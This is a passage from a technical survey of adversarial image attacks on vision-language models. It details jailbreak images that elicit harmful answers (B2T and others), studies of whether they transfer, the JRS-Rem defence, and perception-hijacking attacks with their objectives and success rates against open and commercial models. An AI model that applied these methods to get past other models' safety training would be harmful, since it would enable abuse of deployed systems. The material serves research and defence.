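After the first few tokens, the model is continuing text that is already offensive, so the search mostly optimizes the image to prolong insults and rarely to turn a harmless beginning into a harmful answer. The search therefore does little to optimize the image for forbidden requests made in polite language.

To test how much the preceding text contributes, Kim and colleagues gave two models unaltered images and inserted the beginnings of sentences into the models' replies. Beginnings with very low toxicity scores almost never led to harmful continuations, while the most toxic ones did so about 20% of the time. The text therefore contributes to the attack, but much of the effect still depends on the adversarial image.

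Their alternative pairs harmless sentences with unrelated toxic words. If b₀ to bₖ₋₁ are the first tokens of a harmless sentence, the new terms are

−log p( toxic tokenₖ | b₀, …, bₖ₋₁, image )

The preceding text no longer leads towards harmful output, so the image alone has to cause it. At each step, the attack, called B2T, chooses at random between the new objective and the older one. It uses the older one most of the time, because toxic words in harmless sentences can otherwise make the output incoherent.

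The table compares the two kinds of image on LLaVA-1.5. GPT-4o rated the answers, and only the highest harm rating counted as a success. The second column gives the share of requests whose wording was itself offensive.

| Set of requests | Offensive wording | Ordinary image | Continuation only | B2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 1.5% | 9.2% | 15.9% | 47.5% |
| HarmBench | 1.5% | 22.3% | 28.3% | 51.2% |
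| JailbreakBench | 4.0% | 16.0% | 25.3% | 41.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5% | 12.0% | 20.8% | 55.0% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 71.4% | 27.9% | 53.4% | 59.2% |

B2T gained 16 to 34 points over continuation on the four sets with little offensive wording, but only 6 on RealToxicityPrompts, where most of the text is already toxic. This is the pattern the criticism predicts, but it was less regular on InstructBLIP, where B2T gained 13 points on RealToxicityPrompts and only 9 on StrongREJECT.

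These requests are worded harmlessly but still ask for harmful things. The size of B2T's advantage over continuation also depends on the judge. For AdvBench requests on InstructBLIP, the success rate was 4.8% for continuation and 43.5% for B2T when scored with Perspective. It was 77.9% and 83.6% when scored with Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. Perspective detects offensive language, and B2T trains the image to elicit toxic words, so part of the ninefold increase under Perspective may come from ruder answers rather than more useful help with a harmful task. Scoring harmful compliance is a problem for all of these attacks.

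### Images that jailbreak only the model they were made for

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of whether such images transfer, using more than 40 open models. They made images that raised the probability of predefined harmful answers to a wide range of requests. Every image jailbroke the model it was made with, but none jailbroke an unrelated model, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model.

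Using several models at once, which had helped attacks with ordinary targets, didn't help here. Images made with eight models jailbroke all eight but no others. The search also took about as many steps for eight models as for one, which suggests that an image can hold many separate tricks without containing one that works generally. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that their images had 10 to the power of two million possible versions, compared with at most 10 to the power of 100 for a typical adversarial text.

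Attack images did transfer between near-copies of a model. Four models started from identical parts and differed only in how much extra data they were trained on. An image made with one raised the others' scores for useful harmful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the model used to make it. The effect weakened as training went on, and there was no transfer when the target's connecting module had gone through a separate first stage of training. For the other near-copies, an image made with eight similar models worked almost as well as a direct attack, but an outsider is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a commercial model.

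Qi and colleagues reported some transfer between models in 2023. Images made with MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic outputs from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP and from 9.2% to 17.9% on LLaVA. However, the researchers used text chosen to provoke toxic continuations and reported only the strongest of four images for each pair of models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that an increase in toxicity is not a full jailbreak.

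B2T had similar results. When Kim and colleagues tested its InstructBLIP images on other models, they succeeded on 61.2% of AdvBench requests with MiniGPT-4 but only 14.8% with LLaVA. MiniGPT-4 has the same language model and type of encoder as InstructBLIP, while LLaVA has neither. MiniGPT-4's weak safeguards probably account for some of the 61.2%, since Cheng and colleagues found that it complied with 27.9% of AdvBench requests without any attack.

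*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) traces the failures to how models represent images internally. Suppose two models give identical answers, but the second stores its features in a rotated form. If w is the direction in which the first model reads its features, and an attack changes them by δ, the effect on the first model is w · δ. The same change affects the second model by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation. For the best attack on the first model and a random rotation in H dimensions, the ratio of the second effect to the first averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√H, which is 1/64 for 4,096 dimensions.

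Real models differ by more than a rotation, but measurements supported the idea. Gupta and colleagues found that no two of the models they compared had similar embeddings for the same pictures after the connecting module. When they skipped the encoder and the connecting module and optimised the embeddings directly for a language model, the attack transferred to other models. The obstacle to transfer therefore lies in the encoder and connecting module, which an attacker normally cannot bypass because they can submit only pixels. The result also fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that changing how the connecting module was trained was enough to stop transfer.

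This account can't apply to all adversarial images, because image matching for ordinary targets did fool commercial models, probably because its objective is different. An image that resembles a boat to several encoders has an embedding that other models' connecting modules can handle, since those modules learned from real pictures of boats. If an image is only optimized to make one model's harmful answers more likely, it can have any embedding that works in that model. Jailbreak in Pieces also matches images to a target, a kind of objective that Schaeffer and colleagues did not test.

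They also stress that their failures don't prove that transfer is impossible, and later work reports more success. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes poor transfer to overfitting to the surrogate model, and reports an attack that transfers much better because it restricts the search and uses a smoother objective.

### Recognising harm without refusing

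Researchers disagree about what happens inside a model when an image helps a harmful request succeed. One hypothesis is that the image prevents the model from distinguishing harmful inputs from harmless ones. Wei and colleagues propose instead that the model still recognises the harm but fails to refuse. They object that the evidence for the older hypothesis comes from pairing harmful pictures with vague questions. The altered wording could itself explain the result, they argue, and some harms, such as fraud, are hard to show in a picture. They therefore studied requests whose text was openly harmful.

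For each input, the researchers recorded the language model's internal representation at the last token before the answer. Harmless requests, refused requests and successful jailbreaks formed three distinct groups. If the model had mistaken the jailbreaks for harmless requests, those two groups would probably have overlapped. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about risk or illegality.

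The separation between refusals and jailbreaks is weaker evidence than it seems. The model generates the first word of its answer from this representation, so under either hypothesis the representation should differ depending on whether the model is about to refuse or comply. The distance between jailbreaks and harmless requests is more relevant, though the two also differ in subject matter.

Wei and colleagues then measured how far an image moves a request towards the jailbreak group. Let μ_jail and μ_ref be the average representations of jailbreaks and refusals, and let Δh be the change in a request's representation when the image is added. They define

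d = ( μ_jail − μ_ref ) / ‖ μ_jail − μ_ref ‖
s = Δh · d

The direction d points from refusals to jailbreaks. The jailbreak-related shift, s, is the part of the image's effect that lies along d. Suppose an image changes a two-number representation by (3, 4), and d is (1, 0). Then s is 3, and the remaining change of 4 may carry ordinary information about the image.

Their defence, JRS-Rem, subtracts s · d from the representation if the shift exceeds a fifth of the total change. In the example, the shift is three fifths of the total change of 5, so the defence removes it and leaves (0, 4). Harmless pictures rarely exceed the threshold. With the defence, LLaVA-1.5's scores stayed the same on two standard tests of image understanding and fell from 32.1 to 31.6 on a third.

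Intervening on the direction gave stronger evidence than the grouping did. Pushing refused requests along d turned between 68% and 80% of them into jailbreaks, and attacks succeeded steadily less often as d was removed more strongly. The direction evidently affects whether the model refuses, but these results don't establish what the model has detected.

The table shows attack success without and with JRS-Rem. Both columns use HADES, a collection of harmful requests with matching pictures.

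| Victim | Gradient-based image attack | Vague text with a harmful picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 76.1% → 11.3% | 67.0% → 35.3% |
| ShareGPT4V | 58.2% → 2.6% | 66.8% → 9.2% |
| InternVL-Chat | 31.4% → 7.6% | 67.7% → 3.6% |

Wei and colleagues report that attack success also stayed low when the attacker knew about the defence and had full access to the model. JRS-Rem needs access to the model's internals, which a developer has but a customer of a commercial service doesn't. The tests only covered models with up to 19 billion parameters, so JRS-Rem's effect on much larger models is unknown.

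The defence's main tests don't include Jailbreak in Pieces. The closest case they cover is vague text with a harmful picture, where the defence still let through more than a third of attempts on LLaVA-1.5. This may be because the defence works by undoing the shift away from refusal that the image causes. If the text is harmless on its own, the model wouldn't have refused it anyway, so undoing the shift may not produce a refusal. The defence did much better on the other two models, so this isn't always an obstacle.

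## How much depends on the surrogate resembling the victim?

An attacker who has the victim's own vision encoder doesn't need a surrogate, so these attacks show roughly what is possible when nothing is lost in transfer.

### With the victim's own encoder

Zini and colleagues had this advantage on all four of their victims, but their targeted attack still failed more than half the time. The columns give the budget on a scale from 0 to 255.

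| Victim | 12.75 | 25.5 | 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Quadrupling the budget helped substantially only on Qwen2.5-VL. Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust, but they don't report how close the altered images came to their targets in the encoder. The search ran for only 50 steps, so it may have stopped before the images got close enough. This search took about 100 seconds per image for Qwen2.5-VL, while a search through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

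TokRA, an attack by Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, achieved more with much smaller budgets. Its main victim, Qwen3-VL, passes the image to its language model in four streams, one from the encoder's last layer and three from earlier layers. Each stream contains one embedding for each block of the image. Write fₛᵢ for the embedding in stream s at position i, and y for the target picture, resized to match the photograph. TokRA's objective is

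choose δ to maximise the average of cos( fₛᵢ(x + δ), fₛᵢ(y) ) over all s and i

Each block of the photograph therefore has to match the block in the same position in the target. Each embedding loses the photograph's original content as it takes on the target's.

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar used 469 pairs of photographs, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. An attack counted as successful only if the victim model, in answer to separate questions, named the target as the main object, confirmed that the target was present and denied that the original object was.

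| Budget | Qwen3-VL, confirms the target | Qwen3-VL, passes all three | Qwen2.5-VL, confirms the target | Qwen2.5-VL, passes all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.0% | 8.7% | 38.8% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 80.6% | 38.2% | 79.5% | 33.0% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 64.4% | 96.4% | 66.1% |

With a budget of 4, TokRA passed this test on Qwen2.5-VL in 33% of cases. Zini and colleagues reached 9% on a smaller version of the same model, with three times the budget and a looser test. Some of TokRA's pairs joined similar objects, which made them easier than random pairs, but the difference still suggests that Zini and colleagues' rate was low in large part because of their search.

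Even with the right encoder, success depends on which part of it the attacker matches. On Qwen3-VL with a budget of 4, matching only the last layer's stream succeeded in 12.6% of cases, while matching only the three earlier streams succeeded in 50.1%, more than the full attack's 38.2%. Matching all four streams just before the connecting module transforms them succeeded in 47.1%, so the attacker needs almost nothing beyond the encoder.

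Access to the language model didn't help much either. As a control, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar used gradients from the whole of Qwen3-VL to make it name the target. This attack's success rate stayed at around 24% as the budget rose from 4 to 16. It did well on the question used in the search, but the model often still reported the original object. TokRA sometimes left traces of the original too. In one successful attack, Qwen3-VL described the target's cat lying on the sunlit stone steps of the original photograph.

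On five-second videos, TokRA passed the strict test in 35.9% of cases with a budget of 1, the smallest possible change to a pixel. It achieved almost nothing on photographs with the same budget, but the videos came from a different collection, which may explain some of the gap. TokRA did not converge on LLaVA-1.5 within 500 steps. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar did not test whether its images work on other models or survive compression.

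Untargeted attacks need even less when the encoder is the right one. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, pushed the patch embeddings of CLIP ViT-L/14 away from their original values, with budgets of 2 and 4. They report falls of up to 94.5% in captioning scores and 75.7% in question-answering scores on models that use this encoder. They also prove that a linear connecting module can't cancel the change. If ΔV is the change in the encoder's output, ΔZ the change after the connecting module and W the module's weights, then

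‖ΔZ‖ ≥ σ_min(W) · ‖ΔV‖

where σ_min(W), assumed to be above zero, is the smallest factor by which W stretches any direction. This guarantees that the language model receives something different, though not that it gives a different answer.

### Changing only the surrogate

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much a mismatched encoder weakens an attack. The paper compared its own attack, GDA, with two earlier ones. All the attacks were untargeted, had a budget of 8 and used LLaVA as the victim. The four surrogates included CLIP ViT-L/14, the type of encoder LLaVA uses. A judge model compared LLaVA's description with the original photograph and counted a success if they no longer matched.

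| Surrogate | Attack-Bard | VT-Attack | GDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (LLaVA's own) | 38.4% | 46.0% | 55.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 21.0% | 28.4% | 36.6% |
| SigLIP | 24.6% | 28.4% | 34.2% |
| DINOv2 | 16.4% | 19.2% | 19.6% |

Switching to another CLIP encoder cost each attack at least a third of its success. With DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, each lost more than half. The true losses may be larger, because the judge may also reject some descriptions of unaltered photographs, and Zhang, Bai and colleagues don't report how often that happens. (VT-Attack's results with CLIP ViT-B/16 match those of a fourth attack on every measure, which looks like a copying error.)

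They also kept CLIP ViT-L/14 as the surrogate and changed the victim.

| Victim | Its encoder | VT-Attack | GDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 46.0% | 55.4% |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 31.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | its own design | 31.4% | 39.0% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 27.6% | 38.6% |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 28.2% | 33.2% |

The victims that share the surrogate's encoder were the easiest to fool, but GDA's success rate on them differed by 44 percentage points, so the encoder can't be the only influence. OpenFlamingo is also a weaker model than LLaVA. In a separate test, it misclassified 54% of unaltered pictures, while LLaVA misclassified 7%.

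### Models rely on different parts of the picture

Zhang, Bai and colleagues trace poor transfer to differences in the visual evidence that models use. For each model, they ranked an image's patches by importance and took the top fifth. To measure the overlap between two models' selections, they divided the number of patches in both by the number in at least one. Two random selections would score about 0.11, since they would share 4% of all patches and together cover 36%.

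LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14 had an overlap score of 0.112, no better than chance, even though LLaVA uses that type of encoder. Attention inside the encoder is evidently a poor indication of which image regions the whole model uses. The researchers then used Grad-ECLIP, which finds the patches that contribute most to CLIP's similarity score between an image and its caption. The overlap between these patches and LLaVA's was 0.223, so roughly 36% of each selection was shared, against 20% by chance. With SigLIP, the overlap was 0.164, hardly more than the 0.156 for CLIP's ordinary attention. The claim that regions tied to the caption agree better across models therefore has good support for LLaVA but little for SigLIP.

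A masking test gave further support. Hiding the patches that Grad-ECLIP selected removed more of the important words from a model's caption than hiding the same number of random patches.

GDA concentrates on these regions. GPT-4o describes the original photograph in a short sentence. The attack then moves the image's embedding away from those of the sentence and the original image. It also moves the patches belonging to each noun phrase, such as "a brown dog", away from their original content. Because this external guidance specifies what to remove, GDA needs no target answer.

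GDA also gives the important regions a larger share of the perturbation budget. If M is a pixel's relevance to the caption and M̄ the average relevance, the limit for that pixel is

r · ε + (1 − r) · ε · M / M̄

With ε = 8 and r = 0.2, an irrelevant pixel can change by up to 1.6, and one with twice the average relevance by up to 14.4. The budget of 8 is therefore an average for GDA but a maximum for the other attacks. When every pixel had the same limit, GDA's success on Qwen2.5-VL fell from 39.0% to 31.2%, about the same as VT-Attack's 31.4%, though GDA kept a lead of three to four points on LLaVA and InternVL3. Much of GDA's advantage thus comes from making larger changes to the more relevant pixels.

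Against commercial models, the choice of surrogates made a much bigger difference than the attention to captions. Using only CLIP ViT-L/14, GDA succeeded in 16.6% of attempts on GPT-4o and 12.4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a budget of 16 raised the rates to about 20% at most. With three CLIP surrogates and randomly varied inputs, similar to M-Attack's remedy, GDA reached 80.0% on GPT-4o, 66.8% on Gemini and 81.7% on GPT-5.4. VT-Attack reached 64.3%, 58.5% and 63.7% with the same changes. These rates are untargeted, so they aren't comparable with M-Attack's.

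### When a step on one model works on another

A simple calculation shows why the surrogate matters. Let gₛ and gᵥ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the victim's loss with respect to the pixels, where a higher loss means a more successful attack. For a small step d, the victim's loss changes by approximately gᵥ · d. If the attacker follows the surrogate's gradient, so that d = η · gₛ for some small positive η, the change is

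gᵥ · d = η · ‖gₛ‖ · ‖gᵥ‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the gradients. The step helps against the victim only if the angle is less than 90 degrees.

If an image has two pixels and the surrogate's gradient is (0.04, 0.03), an attacker who brightens the pixels by 4 and 3 units raises the surrogate's loss by 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. Victim A's gradient is (0.03, 0.01), so the same step raises its loss by 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. Victim B's gradient is (0.01, −0.03), so the step changes its loss by 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05, which makes the attack on B slightly worse.

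Researchers applied this idea to image classifiers before LVLMs existed. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) measured the cosine similarity of two models' gradients on handwritten digits. The more similar the gradients, the more the best attacks on the two models resembled each other. The measure gives only a relative ranking, because a victim with small gradients changes little even when the directions match. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) also found that attacks tended to transfer better when gradients were similar, but that other factors affected transfer too.

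The calculation covers one small step, but an attack may take hundreds. According to *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023), a surrogate's gradients can drift from the victim's after the first few steps. An initially good surrogate may therefore become a poor guide as the search continues.

The surrogate has to respond to pixels the way the victim does, but its internal embeddings can differ. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Changes to the pixels worked almost as well on the other classifiers as on those used to make them, while changes to the inner layers usually didn't transfer. Pixel changes that jailbreak LVLMs are an exception, probably because the models represent images differently internally.

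### Surrogate-specific bias

Part of a surrogate's gradient may reflect the peculiarities of that model more than the content of the picture. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) call this part surrogate-specific bias in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*. Most of their evidence concerns models that match images with texts, such as CLIP, rather than LVLMs.

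To expose the surrogate's bias, Yu and colleagues used a CLIP model to make perturbations from ordinary photographs, from random noise and from the average of all the images in a collection. Noise and the average image show no clear objects, so perturbations made from them should depend mainly on that bias. The researchers then added each perturbation to a photograph. On ALBEF and TCL, which are built differently from CLIP, perturbations made from noise or the average image lost more of their effect than those made from photographs. The noise and average-image perturbations kept more of their effect on a second CLIP model. The similarity between the models' gradients followed the same pattern.

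Their attack, DeBias-Attack, uses the average image with a little noise to estimate the bias, and subtracts it. With gₘ for the gradient of the main attack and gᵣ for the reference gradient obtained from the average image, the corrected gradient is

gₘ − β · [ max( gₘ · gᵣ, 0 ) / ‖gᵣ‖² ] · gᵣ

where β sets the strength of the correction. The attack then adds this to an uncorrected gradient before each step.

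In the two-pixel example, suppose the reference gradient is (0, 0.02). A full correction, with β = 1, changes the surrogate's gradient from (0.04, 0.03) to (0.04, 0). If the attacker follows the corrected gradient alone and brightens only the first pixel by 4, victim B's loss rises by 0.04 instead of falling by 0.05. But victim A's loss rises by only 0.12 instead of 0.15, because the correction removed a component that A's gradient also has. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that, to first order, the correction helps if the victim's gradient points away from the reference gradient and may hurt if it points the same way. An attacker without access to the victim can't check which way its gradient points.

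The results with ALBEF as the surrogate fit this rule. Here an attack succeeds if the correct caption ranked first for the clean image but no longer ranks first after the attack.

| Victim | No correction | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| ALBEF (the surrogate) | 100% | 100% |
| TCL, built much like ALBEF | 93.3% | 91.9% |
| CLIP with a transformer encoder | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| CLIP with a convolutional encoder | 59.3% | 70.9% |

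The correction raised success considerably on the two CLIP models but didn't help on TCL, which is closely related to the surrogate. The small fall on TCL means little, since the paper's main results give 97.7% for what appears to be the same attack. Stronger corrections lowered success on the CLIP models again, presumably because they removed useful parts of the gradient. DeBias-Attack also replaces one word of the caption, which an attacker who controls only the image couldn't do. Both columns include that change, so it doesn't explain the gain.

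Yu and colleagues also tried their images on five LVLMs and reported success rates of 67.5% on GPT-4o and 10.5% on BLIP-2. They counted an answer as a success if its similarity to the image fell below the average for unaltered images. About half of the answers to unaltered images would normally meet that condition, which makes 67.5% less impressive and 10.5% hard to reconcile with the definition. The test also compares DeBias-Attack with a different attack rather than with an uncorrected version of itself, so it doesn't show whether the correction helps against LVLMs.

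Mei and colleagues found that adversarial images transferred better to a range of LVLMs when they were made on encoders trained to resist attacks, even though such encoders are harder to fool. This training may weaken responses peculiar to that encoder, so that its gradients depend more on content that other models also use.

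## Can an attack work without an external target?

Most of the attacks so far start from something that the altered image should resemble, such as a picture, a sentence or a sample of harmful text. *Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes this approach because people have to write and filter the target answers, and because attacks built on fixed answers don't exploit the way a model generates text. *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues) adds that a target fixes the direction of the search in advance, which limits how far the answer can move from the truth. In its example, a targeted attack makes the model describe a bird eating an apple as a bird pecking at some food, while the paper's own untargeted attack makes the model describe a person riding a boat with a crocodile on top of it.

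Finding a target takes real work for some jailbreaks. Qi and colleagues had to collect 66 derogatory sentences. Ordinary attacks need little work because a random caption or photograph will do. Using a target doesn't necessarily make an attack weak either, since M-Attack reached 95% success on GPT-4o. An attacker who wants a model to mistake a tank for an ambulance can't use a method that leaves the error to chance. The objection about how models generate text is harder to dismiss.

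### Attention sinks and invented details

When a language model generates a word, it divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens that came before. Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a disproportionately large share. A common explanation is that the model must still assign the attention it doesn't need, and this ends up on tokens that carry little meaning. In LLaVA-1.5's answers, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that up to 73.5% of the sinks were punctuation marks, articles and similar tokens.

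Wang, Zhang and colleagues connect these sinks with hallucination, where a model makes up content. LVLMs learn to describe pictures partly from sample answers by GPT-4, which often describe the picture first and then drift into general remarks, trivial details and associations. Models trained on such answers drift in the same way. The researchers measured how well each sentence fitted the picture and found that the sinks appeared around the point where the fit dropped. The sinks' internal representations also resembled the input as a whole more than other tokens' did. They suggest that a sink acts as a rough summary of the input, and that later words depend on this summary instead of the picture. However, the evidence is correlational, and the drift might cause hallucinations even without the sink.

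Their attack tries to create sinks. At every step, a model that the attacker can fully inspect describes the altered image. Write hᵢ for the representation of answer token i at a middle layer, and h̄ for the average representation of the input. The attack selects the token k whose representation is most similar to h̄ and takes a step towards this objective:

choose δ to minimise CE(A, k) + α · max( 0, c − cos(hₖ, h̄) )

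A is the attention of the later tokens, and CE is the cross-entropy, which falls as more of that attention goes to k. In the simplest form of cross-entropy, a later token that gives k a tenth of its attention adds −log 0.1, or about 2.3, and one that gives k half adds about 0.7. The second term, with weight α, makes k more similar to the whole input until the similarity reaches c, because the sink should hold only incomplete information. The objective doesn't specify an answer, and the choice of k can change whenever the model's description does.

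In one example, LLaVA-1.5 first described a man at a table with a bowl of cereal. After 18 steps, the strongest sink had moved from the word "items" to a punctuation mark, and the model instead described a woman holding a box of cereal.

The paper's best-known result is a rise of up to 10.90 percentage points in hallucinated sentences and 12.74 points in hallucinated words. Both figures come from one pair of models, with images made on LLaVA-1.5 and tested on Shikra, which has the same type of vision encoder. Over the other eleven pairs, the rises were at most 6.1 and 7.3 points. Images made directly on Shikra raised its rates by only 4.9 and 6.0 points, so the largest rises may be partly due to chance.

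Random noise is a useful control because any disturbance might make a model hallucinate more. The table gives the highest rates for noise and for the attack across budgets of 2, 5 and 8, with GPT-4 as the judge and full access to the victim model.

| Victim | Sentences: clean | Sentences: noise | Sentences: attack | Words: clean | Words: noise | Words: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.9% | 63.3% | 68.4% | 64.9% | 70.2% | 70.8% |
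| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.6% | 59.1% | 65.1% | 71.7% | 73.1% | 75.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.1% | 63.4% | 64.6% | 62.8% | 65.9% | 68.0% |
| Shikra | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.9% | 53.2% | 54.8% | 59.1% |

The attack did more harm than noise in every case, but the margin was less than one point in one case and never more than six. The models already hallucinated more than half of what they wrote about clean images, which left less room for an attack to make their output worse. On two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the share of hallucinated words rose by 3.4 and 5.3 points.

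The attack had a larger effect on models with a defence against hallucination. OPERA, a method that penalises attention sinks during generation, cut MiniGPT-4's rate of hallucinated sentences to 43.7% on clean images. The attack raised it to 60.8%, slightly above the undefended model's rate on clean images. This is better evidence that attention is a weak point, because the attack undid a defence designed to counter this behaviour. The attack weakened OPERA less on LLaVA-1.5, where the rate rose from 50.3% to 55.9%.

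### Pushing the image away from itself

A simpler way to do without a target is to make the encoder's output as different as possible from what it was. VEAttack does this with the embeddings of the image's patches. If vᵢ is the embedding of patch i, the objective is

choose δ to minimise the average of cos( vᵢ(x + δ), vᵢ(x) ) over all i

The attack requires only the encoder, with no caption, question or second picture. Mei and colleagues report that it reduced captioning performance by 94.5% at a budget of 4, averaged over three models that use the attacked encoder. They measured performance with CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people. The 94.5% is the drop in that score, from 104.8 to 5.8, and not the share of images on which the attack succeeded.

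The attack's effect depends heavily on which embeddings it moves. LLaVA's connecting module receives the patch embeddings but not the summary embedding that CLIP compares with captions. With a budget of 2, pushing only the summary away cut LLaVA-1.5's score from 115.5 to 43.6, while pushing only the patches away cut it to 10.8. Pushing both away was less effective than pushing the patches alone, leaving a score of 22.0. Mei and colleagues also derive a bound on how much of a change aimed at the summary reaches the patches. Under their assumptions, the ratio is at most slightly more than 3/√n for n patches, or about 0.19 for an encoder with 256 patches.

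The attack also needs little compute. Ten steps were enough for a fall of 84.4%, and the standard 100 steps took 8.5 hours for the COCO captioning test, compared with 65 hours for VT-Attack with 1,000 steps.

VT-Attack is an earlier method with a more complicated objective. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Break the Visual Perception*, added three terms together:

- a feature term, which pushes each patch embedding away from its clean value
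- a relation term, which sorts the clean embeddings into clusters and pushes each one away from the centre of its cluster
- a semantic term, which pushes the summary embedding away from the image's own caption

The relation term addresses a weakness in the first term, which can move an embedding far from its old value but leave it near other embeddings from the same object. For example, one piece of a dog may come to resemble another piece of the same dog. The semantic term needs external guidance from a caption and CLIP's text encoder.

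The caption added little to the attack. Wang, Cao and colleagues scored the victims' captions by their similarity to the clean photographs, so a lower score means a stronger attack. LLaVA's score fell from 31.9 to 20.3 with all three terms and to 20.6 without the caption. On OpenFlamingo and InstructBLIP, the attack was slightly stronger without the caption. The caption helped most against Otter, another model with a CLIP encoder, where the score was 16.8 with it and 17.5 without it.

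These attacks cause wrong answers to many different questions because they damage the embeddings before the question has any influence. After VT-Attack, people judged 91% of Otter's short captions, 72% of its answers to general questions and 83% of its detailed descriptions to be wrong. With a little random noise instead, the figures were 9% to 13%. A comparison attack through the whole model made 81% of the short captions wrong, but only 14% of the answers to general questions.

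The attack is simple, but the attacker needs the right encoder. When Mei and colleagues made VEAttack images with CLIP ViT-L/14 and a budget of 16, MiniGPT-4's captioning score fell from 96.7 to 55.2, but Qwen-VL's fell only from 138.5 to 131.2 and mPLUG-Owl2's from 132.3 to 124.9. Images made on an attack-resistant encoder transferred better, but Qwen-VL still scored 101.4 on them.

### Pushing the image away from its caption

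Li, Yang and colleagues designed their Modality Alignment Breaking Attack (MABA) for victims with a different encoder. It starts from a caption y of the clean photograph and a surrogate CLIP model with image encoder E and text encoder T, and reduces the similarity between the altered image and the caption. It makes the comparison after passing both embeddings through a projector, A:

choose δ to minimise cos( AᵀE(x + δ), AᵀT(y) ) + λ · S(x + δ)

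The projector reduces each embedding from 768 numbers to 676. Training selects the directions with the most mutual information, meaning those in which the embeddings of a picture and its caption reveal the most about each other. Li, Yang and colleagues intend the projector to stand in for the victim's connecting module, which they argue earlier attacks have ignored. But they trained it only on CLIP's embeddings, so it can only focus the attack on what pictures and captions have in common, not reproduce any particular victim's module.

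The second term, S, makes the patches more alike. Suppose an image has two patches, a dog patch with embedding (5, 1) and a lawn patch with embedding (1, 1). Their average is (3, 1), and they differ from it by (2, 0) and (−2, 0). A model uses these differences to tell the dog from the lawn. For an image with hundreds of patches, singular value decomposition finds the main directions in which the patches differ and gives each direction a strength. MABA weakens the ten strongest directions in six middle layers of the surrogate.

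In the main test, none of the victim models used the surrogate's encoder. GPT-4o rated how well their captions matched human-written ones on a scale from 0 to 100. AttackVLM and FOA-Attack were targeted attacks, while MABA only had to make the captions less accurate.

| Victim | Clean | AttackVLM | FOA-Attack | MABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, fine-tuned on COCO | 77.3 | 73.6 | 72.0 | 56.1 |
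| MiniGPT-4 | 63.7 | 46.6 | 46.3 | 16.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 82.0 | 68.5 | 57.5 | 43.0 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 73.9 | 55.7 | 47.1 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 80.5 | 62.3 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| MiniCPM-o | 79.6 | 61.3 | 43.8 | 29.9 |
| InternVL3 | 79.8 | 68.9 | 43.0 | 27.2 |

MABA did the most damage to every model, even though it used one surrogate and FOA-Attack used three. It also lowered the scores of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 81–85 to 39–44. Their accuracy in answering questions fell less, and GPT-5's dropped from 80.9% to 62.2%. Across the open models, yes-or-no questions were the most resistant, probably because reversing a fact about a prominent object is harder than obscuring a detail.

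The test conditions favoured MABA in two ways. Every iterative attack ran for 30 steps, a tenth of what M-Attack uses, and a search for one particular embedding may need more steps than a search for any distant one. Li, Yang and colleagues also trained the projector on the COCO test collection that supplied the 1,000 photographs they attacked. An attacker using MABA would have to caption each photograph and train a projector, which is more work than picking a random target picture.

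Their measurements also count against the claim that targets miss a model's real weak points. They checked what several attacks do to the strongest directions in four widely used encoders. AttackVLM, AnyAttack and FOA-Attack all weakened the top ten, though none was designed to. MABA does so deliberately. They also found that a larger language model gave little protection, since Qwen2.5-VL scored about the same under attack with 3 billion parameters as with 72 billion. The InternVL3 models with a much larger encoder held up better. Both results suggest that the weakness is mostly in the encoder, which picture-matching attacks already exploit.

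Encoders trained to resist attacks were a strong defence. Two versions of LLaVA with such encoders lost only 5.9 and 1.7 points under MABA, although they scored about 13 points lower than LLaVA-OneVision on clean images.

### Why a guide came back

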